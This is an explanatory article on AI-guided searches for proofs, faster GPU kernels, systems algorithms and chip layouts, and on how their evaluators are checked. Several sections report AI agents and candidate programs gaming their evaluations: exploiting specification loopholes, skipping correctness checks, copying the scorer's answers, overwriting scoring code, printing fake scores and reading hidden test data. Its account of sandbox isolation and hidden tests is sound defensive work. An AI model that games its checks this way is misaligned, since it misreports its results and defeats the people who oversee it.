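OpenAI's other mathematical results have been checked less evenly. In October 2026 it released 722 manuscripts from the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without one could contain errors. A Lean proof rules out false steps in a manuscript, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the text. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) cites a later OpenAI preprint and one from Anthropic, both on a central conjecture about how fast computers can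 solve hard logical puzzles. Its reference list labels both "AI-generated, not peer-reviewed" and mentions a Lean version only for Anthropic's.

### Quantum programs with proofs

Shirobokov and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI, used Lean for a different purpose, to find programs that need fewer resources on quantum computers that don't exist yet. Ordinary computers can't simulate most of these programs, so the researchers couldn't score a candidate by running it and required a Lean proof instead.

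For each task, the researchers wrote a Lean file that describes what the program must do and leaves blanks for the program, its resource use and the proofs. Teams of agents running on Google's Gemini 4 model filled in the blanks. The correctness claim is that every run of the program that starts in a state meeting one condition ends in a state meeting another. Resource use is the number of qubits, the basic units of quantum memory, multiplied by the number of T gates, operations that are demanding to run on error-corrected machines.

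| Task | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine of a 25-bit number | more than $1.08\times10^{8}$ | $3.70\times10^{5}$ | more than 290 times |
| Energy loss of a particle in fusion fuel | $5.42\times10^{15}$ | $4.59\times10^{14}$ | 11.8 times |
| Motion of a light-sensitive molecule | $4.98\times10^{15}$ | $6.06\times10^{14}$ | 8.22 times |
| Energies of a drug-metabolising enzyme | $1.09\times10^{12}$ | $4.37\times10^{11}$ | 2.49 times |

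In the fusion task, the program must simulate an alpha particle and 218 electrons moving among 216 fixed protons, with an error of at most 0.01 for every physically allowed electron state. Lean confirmed that the new program meets this specification and uses no more than the stated resources. It did not check that the model describes real fusion fuel well, or that a machine could run the program. Shirobokov and colleagues concede that the scientific programs still need far more resources than the first error-corrected quantum computers will probably have.

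The reductions are less certain than the new costs, because the researchers calculated the earlier costs themselves from published work. They seem to have been careful with the enzyme, since they cut the best published cost, $2.26\times10^{12}$, by about half to include recent improvements before comparing. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) notes that Google's announcement mentions no independent evaluation, but anyone can rerun the proofs because Google published the library, the specifications and the solutions.

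Formal proof also contributed little to the most dramatic figure in the table. The agents first searched among arcsine programs that use only operations an ordinary computer can simulate quickly. Using numerical tests alone, they reduced the cost to $4.15\times10^5$, about 260 times lower than the earlier one. The search with Lean then reduced it by another 11 percent. The other three tasks did not allow this kind of testing.

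Agents that can edit files might try to cheat by weakening the statement or adding a convenient axiom. A separate verifier compared every submission with a frozen copy of the specification, but it couldn't detect errors in the specification. Some agents exploited the way the specification counted Toffoli gates, another type of quantum operation, and improved their official score without making the circuit better. The researchers and agent teams closed such loopholes by revising the specifications. Shirobokov and colleagues write that researchers need to review only the specification before a run, but such a review failed to catch the Toffoli loophole.

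A specification can also be too strict. The fusion program places electrons on a grid, and part of its saving comes from the physical rule that at most two electrons can occupy a grid point. The program incorrectly handles impossible states with three or more electrons at a point, which its specification permits. For the light-sensitive molecule, the researchers matched the earlier work by requiring correct behaviour on all states, including impossible ones. This ruled out any program that saves effort by ignoring the impossible states.

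### Checking the statement

The most direct check is for a specialist to read the statement and every definition it uses, which can be a small job even when the proof is very long. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, describes a file accompanying ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. The file lists twelve main statements, where each one is, and which axioms it uses, so a reviewer can read those statements instead of 249 pages. It gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", so peer review had not yet begun.

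Another method is to prove things that ought to follow from a statement or its definitions. Statement C of the Navier–Stokes problem is that for some starting flow and force, no smooth solution exists. If the Lean definition of a solution contained a contradiction, no flow would satisfy it and C would be trivially true. One can guard against this by proving in Lean that a fluid at rest, with no force on it, counts as a solution.

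DeepMind did something similar with software. Its AlphaProof Code system proved security properties of parts of Signal, a protocol for encrypted messages. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the researchers also tried the system on older versions with known flaws. The system identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not pass verification. If a flawed version had passed, the specification would have been too weak to detect its flaw.

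People can also ask a system to prove the negation of the statement. If it quickly succeeds, as it would for Goldbach's conjecture without "greater than 2", the statement probably lacks a condition. Epoch AI tests AI systems on Erdős problems by asking them to prove either a conjecture or its negation. A quick proof of the conjecture itself is also a reason to recheck the statement, but it is weaker evidence of an error than it used to be, because strong systems can now sometimes settle hard problems in days.

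Translating a formal result back into ordinary language lets mathematicians who don't read Lean judge it. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, did this for a Lean proof about the divisibility of factorials that GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle had produced together. To test whether a Lean statement matches the original problem, the translator should work from the Lean text alone. Even then, a language model may recognise a famous conjecture and write down the usual version, including a condition that the Lean statement omits.

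Translating the Lean statement of problem 124 back into English would probably not have revealed that a condition was missing, because the statement matched the website. The condition was in the third of Erdős's papers, and people looked for it only after Aristotle had solved the problem so easily.

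## Faster computer code, where the candidate can reach the evaluator

Lean can check a proof without running the system that found it, and a checker for circle packings needs only the centres and radii. When the aim is faster code, the candidate is a program, and it has to be run to be timed, usually on the same machine as the evaluator. So besides exploiting gaps in the tests, a candidate may be able to read the evaluator's answers or change its scoring.

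### A test, a timer and a loop

Programmers often rewrite code so that it does the same job in less time. To automate this with a search, people supply a working starting program, a correctness test and a timer. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve's usual loop to encryption code that runs on Google's AI chips. The loop keeps a new version only if it is correct and scores well.

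Many of these searches work on kernels, short routines that a graphics processor (GPU) or similar chip runs over and over, such as one that multiplies two matrices. A language model can rewrite a whole kernel at once, and small speedups add up because the kernel runs so often.

The correctness test usually runs the old and new code on the same inputs and compares the outputs, with a tolerance for rounding. This is much weaker than a proof, since a bug that affects one input in a thousand has about a 90 percent chance of passing 100 random tests. Timing is also inexact, because the same program's running time varies slightly between runs. If 1,000 equally fast versions are each timed once, with a typical error of 2 percent, the luckiest will look about 6 percent faster than it is. Timing that version again removes most of this overestimate.

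### Gains in real use

Google has used a scheduling rule written by AlphaEvolve in its data centres, where a program called Borg decides which machine runs which job. A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have spare capacity, and VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that the rule targets this waste. In May 2025 Novikov and colleagues announced that the rule had been running for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. The rule is short, readable code, so engineers can predict what it will do and fix it if it goes wrong.

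AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones. This made an important kernel 23 percent faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent, so the kernel must have taken up only about 5 percent of that time. AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a heavily optimised kernel in many language models, by up to 32.5 percent. It also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google put the change into an upcoming AI chip after verifying that the circuit still worked.

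In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing these chips. In two days it found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. It also cut the extra writing to storage in Google's Spanner database by 20 percent, and compiler changes based on its results made software take up nearly 9 percent less space. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, used it to speed up models of the forces between atoms roughly fourfold. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for Google Cloud customers in December 2025, and it became generally available in July 2026.

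Google published all of these figures itself, and outsiders can't inspect its data centres. The 0.7 percent figure is more convincing than most, because it describes a live system over a long period and Google would lose money by keeping a bad rule. The customers' results are harder to judge, because doubling a program's speed is much more impressive if experts had already tuned it.

Outside researchers have reported gains on smaller tasks. AgentDiscover, the system by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, lets an AI agent direct its own search. It produced a GPU kernel that ran in 2,080 microseconds, compared with 2,198 for the kernel from the best earlier system they list. Each system's result came from a single run, so the 5 percent difference is only weak evidence that AgentDiscover searches better.

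AgentDiscover was also tried on a programming test published by Anthropic, in which the code runs on a simulated processor. The simulator counts the processor's cycles, so the score doesn't depend on how busy the real machine is. With $100 of language model use, AgentDiscover reached 960 cycles and the next best system reached 1,098. The unoptimised program took about 154 times as many cycles as AgentDiscover's.

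### How systems researchers design evaluators

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Barbarians at the Gate* that research on computer systems, such as networks, databases and cloud services, is especially well suited to this kind of search. A researcher can run a new algorithm on recorded workloads and measure the result. Correctness is often easy to check. For example, a load balancer only has to place every job somewhere. The code that needs rewriting also tends to be short enough for people to read afterwards. The team tried 11 tasks, mainly with OpenEvolve. Every search finished within 12 hours and cost at most $20, not counting the researchers' time setting it up.

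The most impressive result concerns language models made up of many parts called experts, only a few of which process any given piece of text. Heavily used experts overload their GPUs, so the system copies them and spreads the copies across GPUs. A public program by DeepSeek took about 540 milliseconds to work out a new arrangement, while an unpublished program from a leading AI laboratory took 19.6 milliseconds.

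The laboratory's program sorts the experts by load and deals them out to the GPUs, reversing direction after each round. If four experts have loads of 9, 7, 4 and 2 and there are two GPUs, the first round gives 9 to GPU A and 7 to GPU B. The second gives 4 to B and 2 to A, so each GPU has a total load of 11. Without the reversal, A would have 13 and B would have 9.

OpenEvolve started from DeepSeek's program, found the same back-and-forth pattern and applied it more widely. Its program balanced the load equally well and took 3.7 milliseconds, about five times as fast as the laboratory's program, although the paper's summary table gives a factor of only two. The language models had probably never seen the laboratory's code, so OpenEvolve seems to have rediscovered the pattern independently and improved on it. The evidence of independent discovery is weaker for a database task, where OpenEvolve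 started from random schedules and arrived at the best published algorithm. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the paper describing it in training.

For another task, the search produced a policy for renting spot instances, which are cloud machines that cost 60 to 90 percent less than ordinary ones but can become unavailable at any moment. Any policy that missed a job's deadline was invalid. The best published policy took every available spot instance when a job fell behind, so it could waste time restarting on machines that soon became unavailable. The new policy tracks how stable the supply has been and sometimes waits for a better machine. On average, it saved 7 percent more than the published policy.

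The evaluator used only 30 percent of the recorded workloads during the search, and the researchers then tested the final policy on the full set. This makes it harder for a search to succeed by fitting a few recordings. When the researchers based the search on a single pattern of spot availability, the resulting policies did worse on other patterns.

Combining two goals in one score was more difficult. In one task, a database sends the rows of a table to a language model, which can skip some work when a row begins with the same text as the row before it. The candidate has to reorder the rows and columns so that this happens as often as possible, and it has to do so quickly. The score was

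$$\tfrac12 H + \tfrac12\cdot\frac{1}{1+t},$$

where $H$ is the share of the text that the model can reuse and $t$ is the time the reordering takes. Suppose $t$ is in seconds. A program with $H=0.70$ that takes one second scores $0.35+0.25=0.60$. One with $H=0.50$ that takes a quarter of a second scores $0.25+0.40=0.65$ and wins. But on a large table it could easily be the worse program, because it saves three-quarters of a second once and then makes the language model do more work on row after row.

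The winning program in the actual search kept $H$ about the same and ran about three times as fast, so the weights did no visible harm. Cheng and colleagues say they struggled to choose weights for the load balancer too. They suggest that future systems could learn what researchers want by asking them to choose between pairs of solutions.

They also recommend using several measures at once and adding tests to catch cheating. In one of their searches, some candidates skipped a stage of the evaluation and still scored highly. Since realistic tests are slow, they suggest screening candidates with a rough simulator, testing the survivors in a more detailed one, and running only the best on the real system.

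### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced a system for writing kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its GPUs. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which starts from code written with PyTorch, a popular library for neural networks. A language model translates this code into CUDA, and the system checks that both versions give the same output within a tolerance. An evolutionary search then looks for faster versions.

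They reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of 250 tasks. The median speed-up was 1.52 times on those tasks and 1.34 times on all 250. They claimed speed-ups of 50 times or more for a few operations. They also released more than 17,000 kernels, which they called verified. The publicity focused on the largest speed-ups, of 10 to 100 times.

The kernels were public, so other programmers could run them. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had claimed a speed-up. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle mistake in the code. Clark (2025) writes in his newsletter, *Import AI 401*, that a Twitter user took another look at the kernels and found that some had cheated the evaluation.

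Sakana admitted the problem within days. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes its statement that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. A longer copy of the statement in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* mentions further exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised to readers, said it had strengthened the evaluation and promised a revised paper.

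An enormous speed-up should have prompted a closer look, but it isn't proof of cheating. One of the operations with a claimed speed-up of at least 50 times was multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. Multiplying by such a matrix only rescales the rows of the other matrix. For two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, this takes a million multiplications, while code that treats the diagonal matrix like any other needs a billion, so a very large speed-up could be real.

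Hardware limits give a better test. Suppose a GPU can read at most 3 trillion bytes a second, and a task requires it to read 3 billion bytes from memory. No correct kernel can finish in less than a millisecond, so a measured time of a tenth of a millisecond means that either the kernel or the timing is wrong. An exploit that makes a kernel appear 1.5 times faster would usually pass this test, so claims of modest speedups also need checking.

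Sakana AI has since replaced the original claims on its page with a summary of the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. It states that existing benchmarks for GPU code have exploitable loopholes and test too narrow a range of conditions. The revised work introduces a benchmark, robust-kbench, and uses language models to filter out incorrect kernels before they run on the hardware. It still reports kernels that run faster than PyTorch, but the summary no longer gives a headline speed-up figure.

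### More exploits in coding benchmarks

A general-purpose model can find an exploit like Sakana's without an evolutionary search. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast GPU kernel. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated for comparison, and returned it. The program would have been useless outside the test, where there is no ready-made answer to copy.

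Researchers can measure reward hacking directly by keeping a second, more realistic set of tests that the search never sees. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies this method to GPU kernels and other algorithms, with three leading models and thousands of runs. The sign of reward hacking is that the visible score rises while performance on the hidden tests stays flat or falls.

A laboratory can also notice an exploit by comparing benchmarks. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the AI company Poolside reports that one of its models gained 20 percent on a benchmark of programming tasks over a weekend of reinforcement learning. The new score would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. It had not improved in the same way on other benchmarks, so the company's researchers suspected an exploit and soon found one. This method works only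 if the other benchmarks don't share the flaw.

Errors in the tests can encourage exploits. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, includes nine whose tests require something that the problem statement doesn't specify. The tests may accept only an arbitrary one of several valid answers. Some test cases contradict the statement, for example by requiring a zero where it specifies positive whole numbers. Exploits were much more common on problems like these. Programs that follow the problem statement are unlikely to pass such tests, so a search that keeps only passing programs will discard them and keep any that pass by cheating.

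### How AgentDiscover's evaluators failed

Cheng and colleagues chose systems problems because the solutions seemed easy to verify. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found serious flaws when they prepared evaluators for a set of problems that included several of the same ones. They group the flaws into incomplete checks, scoring that the candidate can influence, and leaks of hidden test data.

| Task | Weakness | Score without the exploit | Score with it |
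|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a signal | output length not checked | 0.7948 | 0.9259 |
| Reordering a table | contents not checked | 0.737 | 0.994 |
| Cleaning a signal | candidate could alter the scoring | 0.7948 | about 200,000,000 |
| Balancing experts, balance score | candidate could read future workloads | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Balancing experts, task score | earlier outputs revealed the workloads | 0.153 | 0.201 |

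The first row is the two-point signal described earlier, from a task where even the exact right answer scores only 0.727. The evaluator for the table task had a similar gap. It measured how much text each row shared with the row before it, but didn't check that the rows came from the original table. One candidate discarded the table and returned the same long row repeatedly, so every row after the first matched perfectly. Neither exploit needed access to the evaluator. The fix is to compare the output with a trusted copy of the task's data before scoring it, and to reject any output with missing or altered contents.

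Missing checks may have raised published scores too. On the signal task, two earlier systems, ShinkaEvolve and CORAL, scored 0.8171 and 0.8229. When Farahbakhsh and colleagues reran them with the repaired evaluator, they scored only 0.7635 and 0.7790. Single runs vary a great deal, which could also explain the drops. OpenEvolve's score rose from 0.6420 to 0.7286.

The absurd score in the third row arose because the candidate ran in the same process as the scoring code and shared its memory, which let the candidate replace one of the functions used to calculate the score. Another candidate printed a made-up score and stopped, and the evaluator reported that number as the result. The table task had a related weakness, because the files used to return answers could contain instructions that ran when the evaluator opened them. To fix these faults, the researchers ran each candidate separately,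 accepted only plain data of the expected type from it, and calculated the score in a process where the candidate had never run.

The load-balancing task failed because its future workloads were not hidden from the candidates. A candidate is supposed to use past workloads to predict which experts will be busy, and place the experts accordingly. Its score is based on the next recorded workload. The agent directing the search could not open the file with the future workloads, but the programs it submitted could. Programs that read the file raised the balance score from 0.25 to 0.44. The researchers tried rejecting programs that contained certain words, but this failed because a program can refer to a file indirectly. They then removed the data from the place where candidates run.

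The information also leaked through feedback. The agent received whatever its programs printed, and every evaluation used the same workloads in the same order. Some candidates printed the workloads they encountered, and later candidates had the answers built in. This raised the task score from 0.153 to 0.201. The gain was almost twice the gap between the best and worst of the five systems compared, whose legitimate scores ranged from 0.127 to 0.153. A score of 0.201 is also harder to recognize as false than a score of 200 million, and could easily pass for a breakthrough.

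### Isolating the evaluator

AgentDiscover now separates the agent that directs the search, the programs it submits, and the evaluator from one another. The agent works in its own sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer that doesn't contain the evaluator. When it submits a program, a server copies the program into another sandbox, normally without network access, and runs it there. The server collects the hidden test data before the first candidate exists and stores it where no agent can see it. Cutting off the network also keeps a candidate from acting on machines outside the test.

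Isolation can slow the search. Farahbakhsh and colleagues stop the leak in the load-balancing task by withholding everything a candidate prints, including its error messages. But these messages help a language model correct its mistakes. In Sakana's system, models translated more programs successfully when they could see what had gone wrong, and Cheng and colleagues recommend giving the search detailed feedback. A reasonable compromise is to give full details on practice data and only a score on the hidden data.

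*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) used a stricter sandbox for a genetics problem, finding the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. Candidate programs couldn't read or write files, use the network or call the operating system, and could load little besides numerical libraries. The aim was to make the search improve the algorithm itself instead of exploiting outside resources.

It produced an algorithm that ran 11 times as fast as STREME, a standard program for the task. In tests on 132 proteins, the algorithm was also better at telling real binding sites from shuffled DNA, with an average score of 0.842 against STREME's 0.803, where guessing gives 0.5. Smith had designed an elaborate procedure of hypotheses and predictions for the search, but later found that asking the same model for many separate attempts worked at least as well and cost far less.

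## Chip layout, where a quick proxy stands in for a slow measurement

A GPU kernel runs in a fraction of a second, so a search for faster code can time every candidate, but evaluating a chip layout properly can take three days. Google's chip-layout system therefore learned from a quick estimate of each layout's quality, and since 2021 specialists have argued about whether its layouts beat those of human engineers.

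### Why the real results are slow

Designers divide a chip into dozens of blocks. A block contains millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic gates, and up to a few hundred macros, which are much larger components such as memory arrays. The task is to decide where the macros go. Other software then fits the standard cells around them and connects everything with wires. It can treat standard cells as points because they are so small, but macros are too large for this approximation.

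*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers usually lay out a chip. They place the macros by hand, wait up to 72 hours for commercial software to evaluate the layout, and repeat the process for months. They want low power consumption, a small area and short wires. They also need every signal to arrive in time, so the software reports how late the latest signal is and the total lateness of all late signals.

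Nobody can predict these timings accurately until the wires are routed. Igor Markov, a chip-design specialist and one of the system's main critics, explains in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that the choice of which wires get the shortest route and which take detours determines which signals become slow and which wires interfere with each other.

Reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of scored examples. At 72 hours each, 10,000 evaluations run one after another would take 82 years, so Mirhoseini and colleagues wanted a score that took only a few milliseconds to calculate.

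### The proxy and its weights

Google's system, later named AlphaChip, places the macros one at a time on a grid of roughly 30 by 30 cells, starting with the largest. A fast method that treats connections as springs then places the standard cells, grouped into a few thousand clusters. Only at this point does the system receive a reward:

$$R = -W - \lambda C - \gamma D$$

- $W$ is the estimated wire length. For each group of connected components, the program draws the smallest box around them and adds its width and height. If the components are at (0,0), (3,1) and (2,4), the estimate is $3+4=7$. The real wire can be longer, for example if it has to take a detour.
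- $C$ is congestion. The program draws a simple route for every connection, works out how much of the wiring space in each grid cell is in use, and averages the most crowded 10 percent.
- $D$ is density, which measures how tightly components fill the grid cells. The system also has a fixed limit, and can't place a macro where it would make a cell more than 60 percent full.

The formula does not include power or timing. Mirhoseini and colleagues used wire length as a proxy for both, since shorter wires tend to reduce power use and improve timing.

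People choose the weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ and can set them differently for each block. Mirhoseini and colleagues set both to 0.01. An earlier version of the work, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), had a limit on density instead of a density term.

In this invented example, the weight $\lambda$ on congestion determines which layout wins. Layout A has a wire length of 0.10 and congestion of 0.90. Layout B has a wire length of 0.12 and congestion of 0.70. Their densities are equal, so the scores below omit density, and the lower score wins. With $\lambda=0.05$, A scores $0.10+0.045=0.145$ and B scores $0.12+0.035=0.155$, so A wins. With $\lambda=0.2$, A scores 0.28 and B scores 0.26, so B wins. They tie at $\lambda=0.1$.

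If A's wires fit, A is the better layout, because its wires are shorter and B's extra space is worth little. If they don't fit, A may be unusable. Mirhoseini and colleagues treat congestion as a limit when they judge finished layouts, and a layout fails if its congestion goes much over 1 percent on the commercial tool's measure. But the weighted sum rewards every reduction in congestion, even when the wires already fit.

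The researchers tried several congestion weights on one block and ran the resulting layouts through the commercial software. Larger weights reduced congestion up to a point but made the wires longer. A weight of 0.1 gave the best compromise, and timing improved too. Choosing the weight for the quick proxy therefore required the slow measurement.

### The claim and the evidence from Google's chips

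Mirhoseini and colleagues trained the system on 20 blocks from Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and then trained it further on each of five new blocks for up to six hours. They claimed that its layouts were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". The human layouts came from the production design of the previous TPU. In each pair below, the human result comes first, and lower is better.

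| Block | Latest signal (picoseconds late) | Total lateness (nanoseconds) | Power (watts) | Wire length (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 / 84 | 47.6 / 23.3 | 3.74 / 3.59 | 51.12 / 51.29 |
| 2 | 75 / 59 | 98.1 / 170 | 3.56 / 3.13 | 62.92 / 59.11 |
| 3 | 18 / 11 | 0.2 / 2.2 | 1.42 / 1.38 | 20.74 / 20.80 |
| 4 | 58 / 52 | 17.9 / 0.7 | 2.17 / 2.21 | 29.16 / 28.50 |
| 5 | 107 / 68 | 97.2 / 141.0 | 3.23 / 3.28 | 37.99 / 36.59 |

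AlphaChip did better on the signal that arrived latest in all five blocks, but worse on total lateness across all signals in three of them. It used less power in three blocks and less wire in three. This is impressive for six hours of work, but "comparable" describes the result better than "superior".

The AlphaChip paper also compares its method with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout. Simulated annealing always keeps improvements, and sometimes keeps a change for the worse so that it doesn't get stuck. Its layouts had 14.4 percent more wire and 24.1 percent more congestion than AlphaChip's, but these were proxy values, and the paper gives no final chip measurements for simulated annealing.

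The six hours also leave out 48 hours of training on the first 20 blocks. By the paper's own accounting, AlphaChip used 1,920 CPU-hours per block and simulated annealing used 2,880. The same accounting gives 19,200 CPU-hours for the earlier training. Dividing that among the five test blocks raises AlphaChip's total to 5,760 CPU-hours per block, twice the figure for simulated annealing. For a company that lays out hundreds of blocks, the training would add little to the total for each one.

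Google has kept using AlphaChip. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that the system supplied 10 layouts for the TPU v5e, 15 for the v5p and 25 for the next generation, Trillium, plus 7 for a general-purpose processor. The paper also describes a May 2020 study in which engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks by their final measurements. AlphaChip came first most often, followed by human experts and then two commercial programs. It beat one program 13 to 4 and the other 15 to 1, with ties on the remaining blocks.

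Markov suggests that Google may have used its own method for reasons other than quality. Goldie and colleagues reply that the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project and that its engineers took a long time to trust the layouts. Google's long use of the method is good evidence, but outsiders can't check it, as with AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule. Software licences also prevented Google from publishing details of the comparison with the commercial programs.

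### The replication

Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the work with public chip designs. They had to reconstruct parts of the method that Google had released only in compiled form. In 2023 they reported that simulated annealing and a commercial program both did better than Google's system. Cheng and Kahng aren't neutral, because they helped write RePlAce, a layout program that Google's paper claimed to beat.

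Goldie and colleagues objected that the 2023 study had severely weakened the method. It skipped the training on earlier blocks, which they compare to testing a version of AlphaGo that had never seen a game of Go. It used 26 processes to collect experience instead of Google's 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16. They also objected that it stopped some training runs too early and that its designs used older 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing technology, while Google's chips were below 7 nanometres.

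The San Diego team answered most of this in a larger, peer-reviewed study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. They started from the trained model Google released in 2024, used 256 collecting processes, trained for twice as long as recommended, and added 7-nanometre designs. They kept 8 GPUs, citing a Google paper that recommends that setup. They also improved simulated annealing by regularly copying the best of 80 parallel runs over the others.

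The results for one large design, a four-core processor called BlackParrot in 45-nanometre technology, show the problem with the proxy very clearly:

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Latest signal (picoseconds late) | Total lateness (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 230 | 3,013 |
| AlphaChip with Google's trained model | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 230 | 1,487 |
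| Commercial program | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 144 | 356 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | 191 | 868 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 97 | 322 |

The human layout has the worst proxy cost but the best timing. Simulated annealing has the best proxy cost and by far the greatest total lateness. The weights help explain this. Cheng and colleagues gave wire length a weight of 1 and each of the other terms 0.5, after Google engineers advised them to lower the density weight from 1. With these weights, wire length makes up only 7 percent of AlphaChip's proxy cost in the table. Most of the proxy cost therefore penalizes crowding of components and wires, which the human expert packed more tightly without harming the result.

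Across nine combinations of design and technology, simulated annealing had a better proxy cost than AlphaChip in six and shorter wires in seven. AlphaChip had less total lateness in more than half of the nine. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip overall in five of six cases.

Training on earlier blocks did help, as Goldie and colleagues had argued. On BlackParrot it reduced AlphaChip's wire length from 47.8 metres to 33.2. On the largest test, a 7-nanometre design with 532 macros, AlphaChip failed to learn without this training, and with it took 189 hours to reach a proxy cost of 0.707. Simulated annealing reached 0.693 in 10 hours. But on the smaller designs, training from scratch reached good layouts about as quickly. Google had also written in its 2022 documentation that training from scratch matched or beat the published results, which makes it easier to understand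 why the first study skipped training on earlier blocks.

Another objection was that the commercial program came out years after Google's method. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested its 2019 version on one small 7-nanometre design. That version produced wires 13 percent shorter than AlphaChip's, but somewhat worse timing.

### How well the proxy tracks the final result

The BlackParrot table compares different methods. A search also needs the proxy to rank its own layouts correctly, so Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of one small design and measured them fully. They compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation:

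$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked the opposite way}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A value of 1 means the proxy and the final measure always agree about which of two layouts is better, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance.

| Final measure | $\tau$ in 2023, 45 nm | $\tau$ in the update, 7 nm | Pairs ranked correctly in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire length | 0.257 | 0.402 | 70% |
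| Power | 0.048 | 0.320 | 66% |
| Latest signal | 0.200 | 0.051 | 53% |
| Total lateness | 0.048 | 0.090 | 55% |

With only 30 layouts, a value within about 0.25 of zero could easily arise by chance. So the update gives good evidence that the proxy tracks wire length and power to some extent, but no real evidence that it tracks timing.

Goldie and colleagues note that the 2023 correlations were mostly positive, and that useful proxies are often noisy. They also criticise that study for using a single 45-nanometre design, not tuning its weights for the older technology, and including only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9. The last criticism is partly fair, because a proxy that easily separates good layouts from terrible ones can look useless when only good ones are compared. The update has a similar cut-off of 1.0. But late in a search, the remaining choices are among good layouts, so success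 at that stage depends on these correlations.

Layouts with nearly the same proxy cost can differ widely in timing. Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the same design. The proxy cost varied only from 0.934 to 0.965, while total lateness varied from about 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Mirhoseini and colleagues had also repeated their training, with eight random starting points, and found very little variation, but they reported only proxy values. A difference in timing between two single layouts may therefore be luck, in the 2021 results as well as in the BlackParrot table.

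### Markov's critique and the addendum in *Nature*

In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) combined the first San Diego study with an unpublished one by another group at Google, and concluded that Google's method was worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. He added that no reinforcement-learning method finished in the top five of an open research contest in 2023. In a 2024 article, he argues that the original paper used too few test blocks, didn't count the earlier training in its six-hour figure, and claimed better timing from a method that never measured timing. The last point is fair as a criticism of the proxy, but Mirhoseini and colleagues did measure the timing of the finished layouts.

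Goldie and colleagues reply that Markov co-wrote the unpublished study and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that he disclosed neither. They say an internal Google committee found that the study's experiments did not support its conclusions. Markov also repeats allegations of research fraud from a former Google employee's lawsuit. Goldie and colleagues deny them and cite a court declaration that the employee told a Google investigator he had no evidence of fraud.

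*Nature* added a note to the paper in September 2023 saying that people had questioned its performance claims. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum by the original team. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the addendum, the trained model and the name AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues quote a *Nature* editor who wrote that "there is little that actually needs correcting". Markov thinks the addendum mostly repeats earlier arguments and adds a result for one more confidential block.

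The editors' decision means they found no reason to correct the paper. It doesn't replace an independent replication, and as of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful published replication.

### Which comparison counts

Google's success against its own engineers and AlphaChip's losses in San Diego can both be real, because the two comparisons used different chips and different human designers. Google compared AlphaChip with the TPU design team, which had worked on its layouts for months, though Markov objects that the paper doesn't report the engineers' qualifications or effort. In San Diego, volunteers from IBM Research, ETH Zurich and the university made the human layouts, spending less than 12 hours on each.

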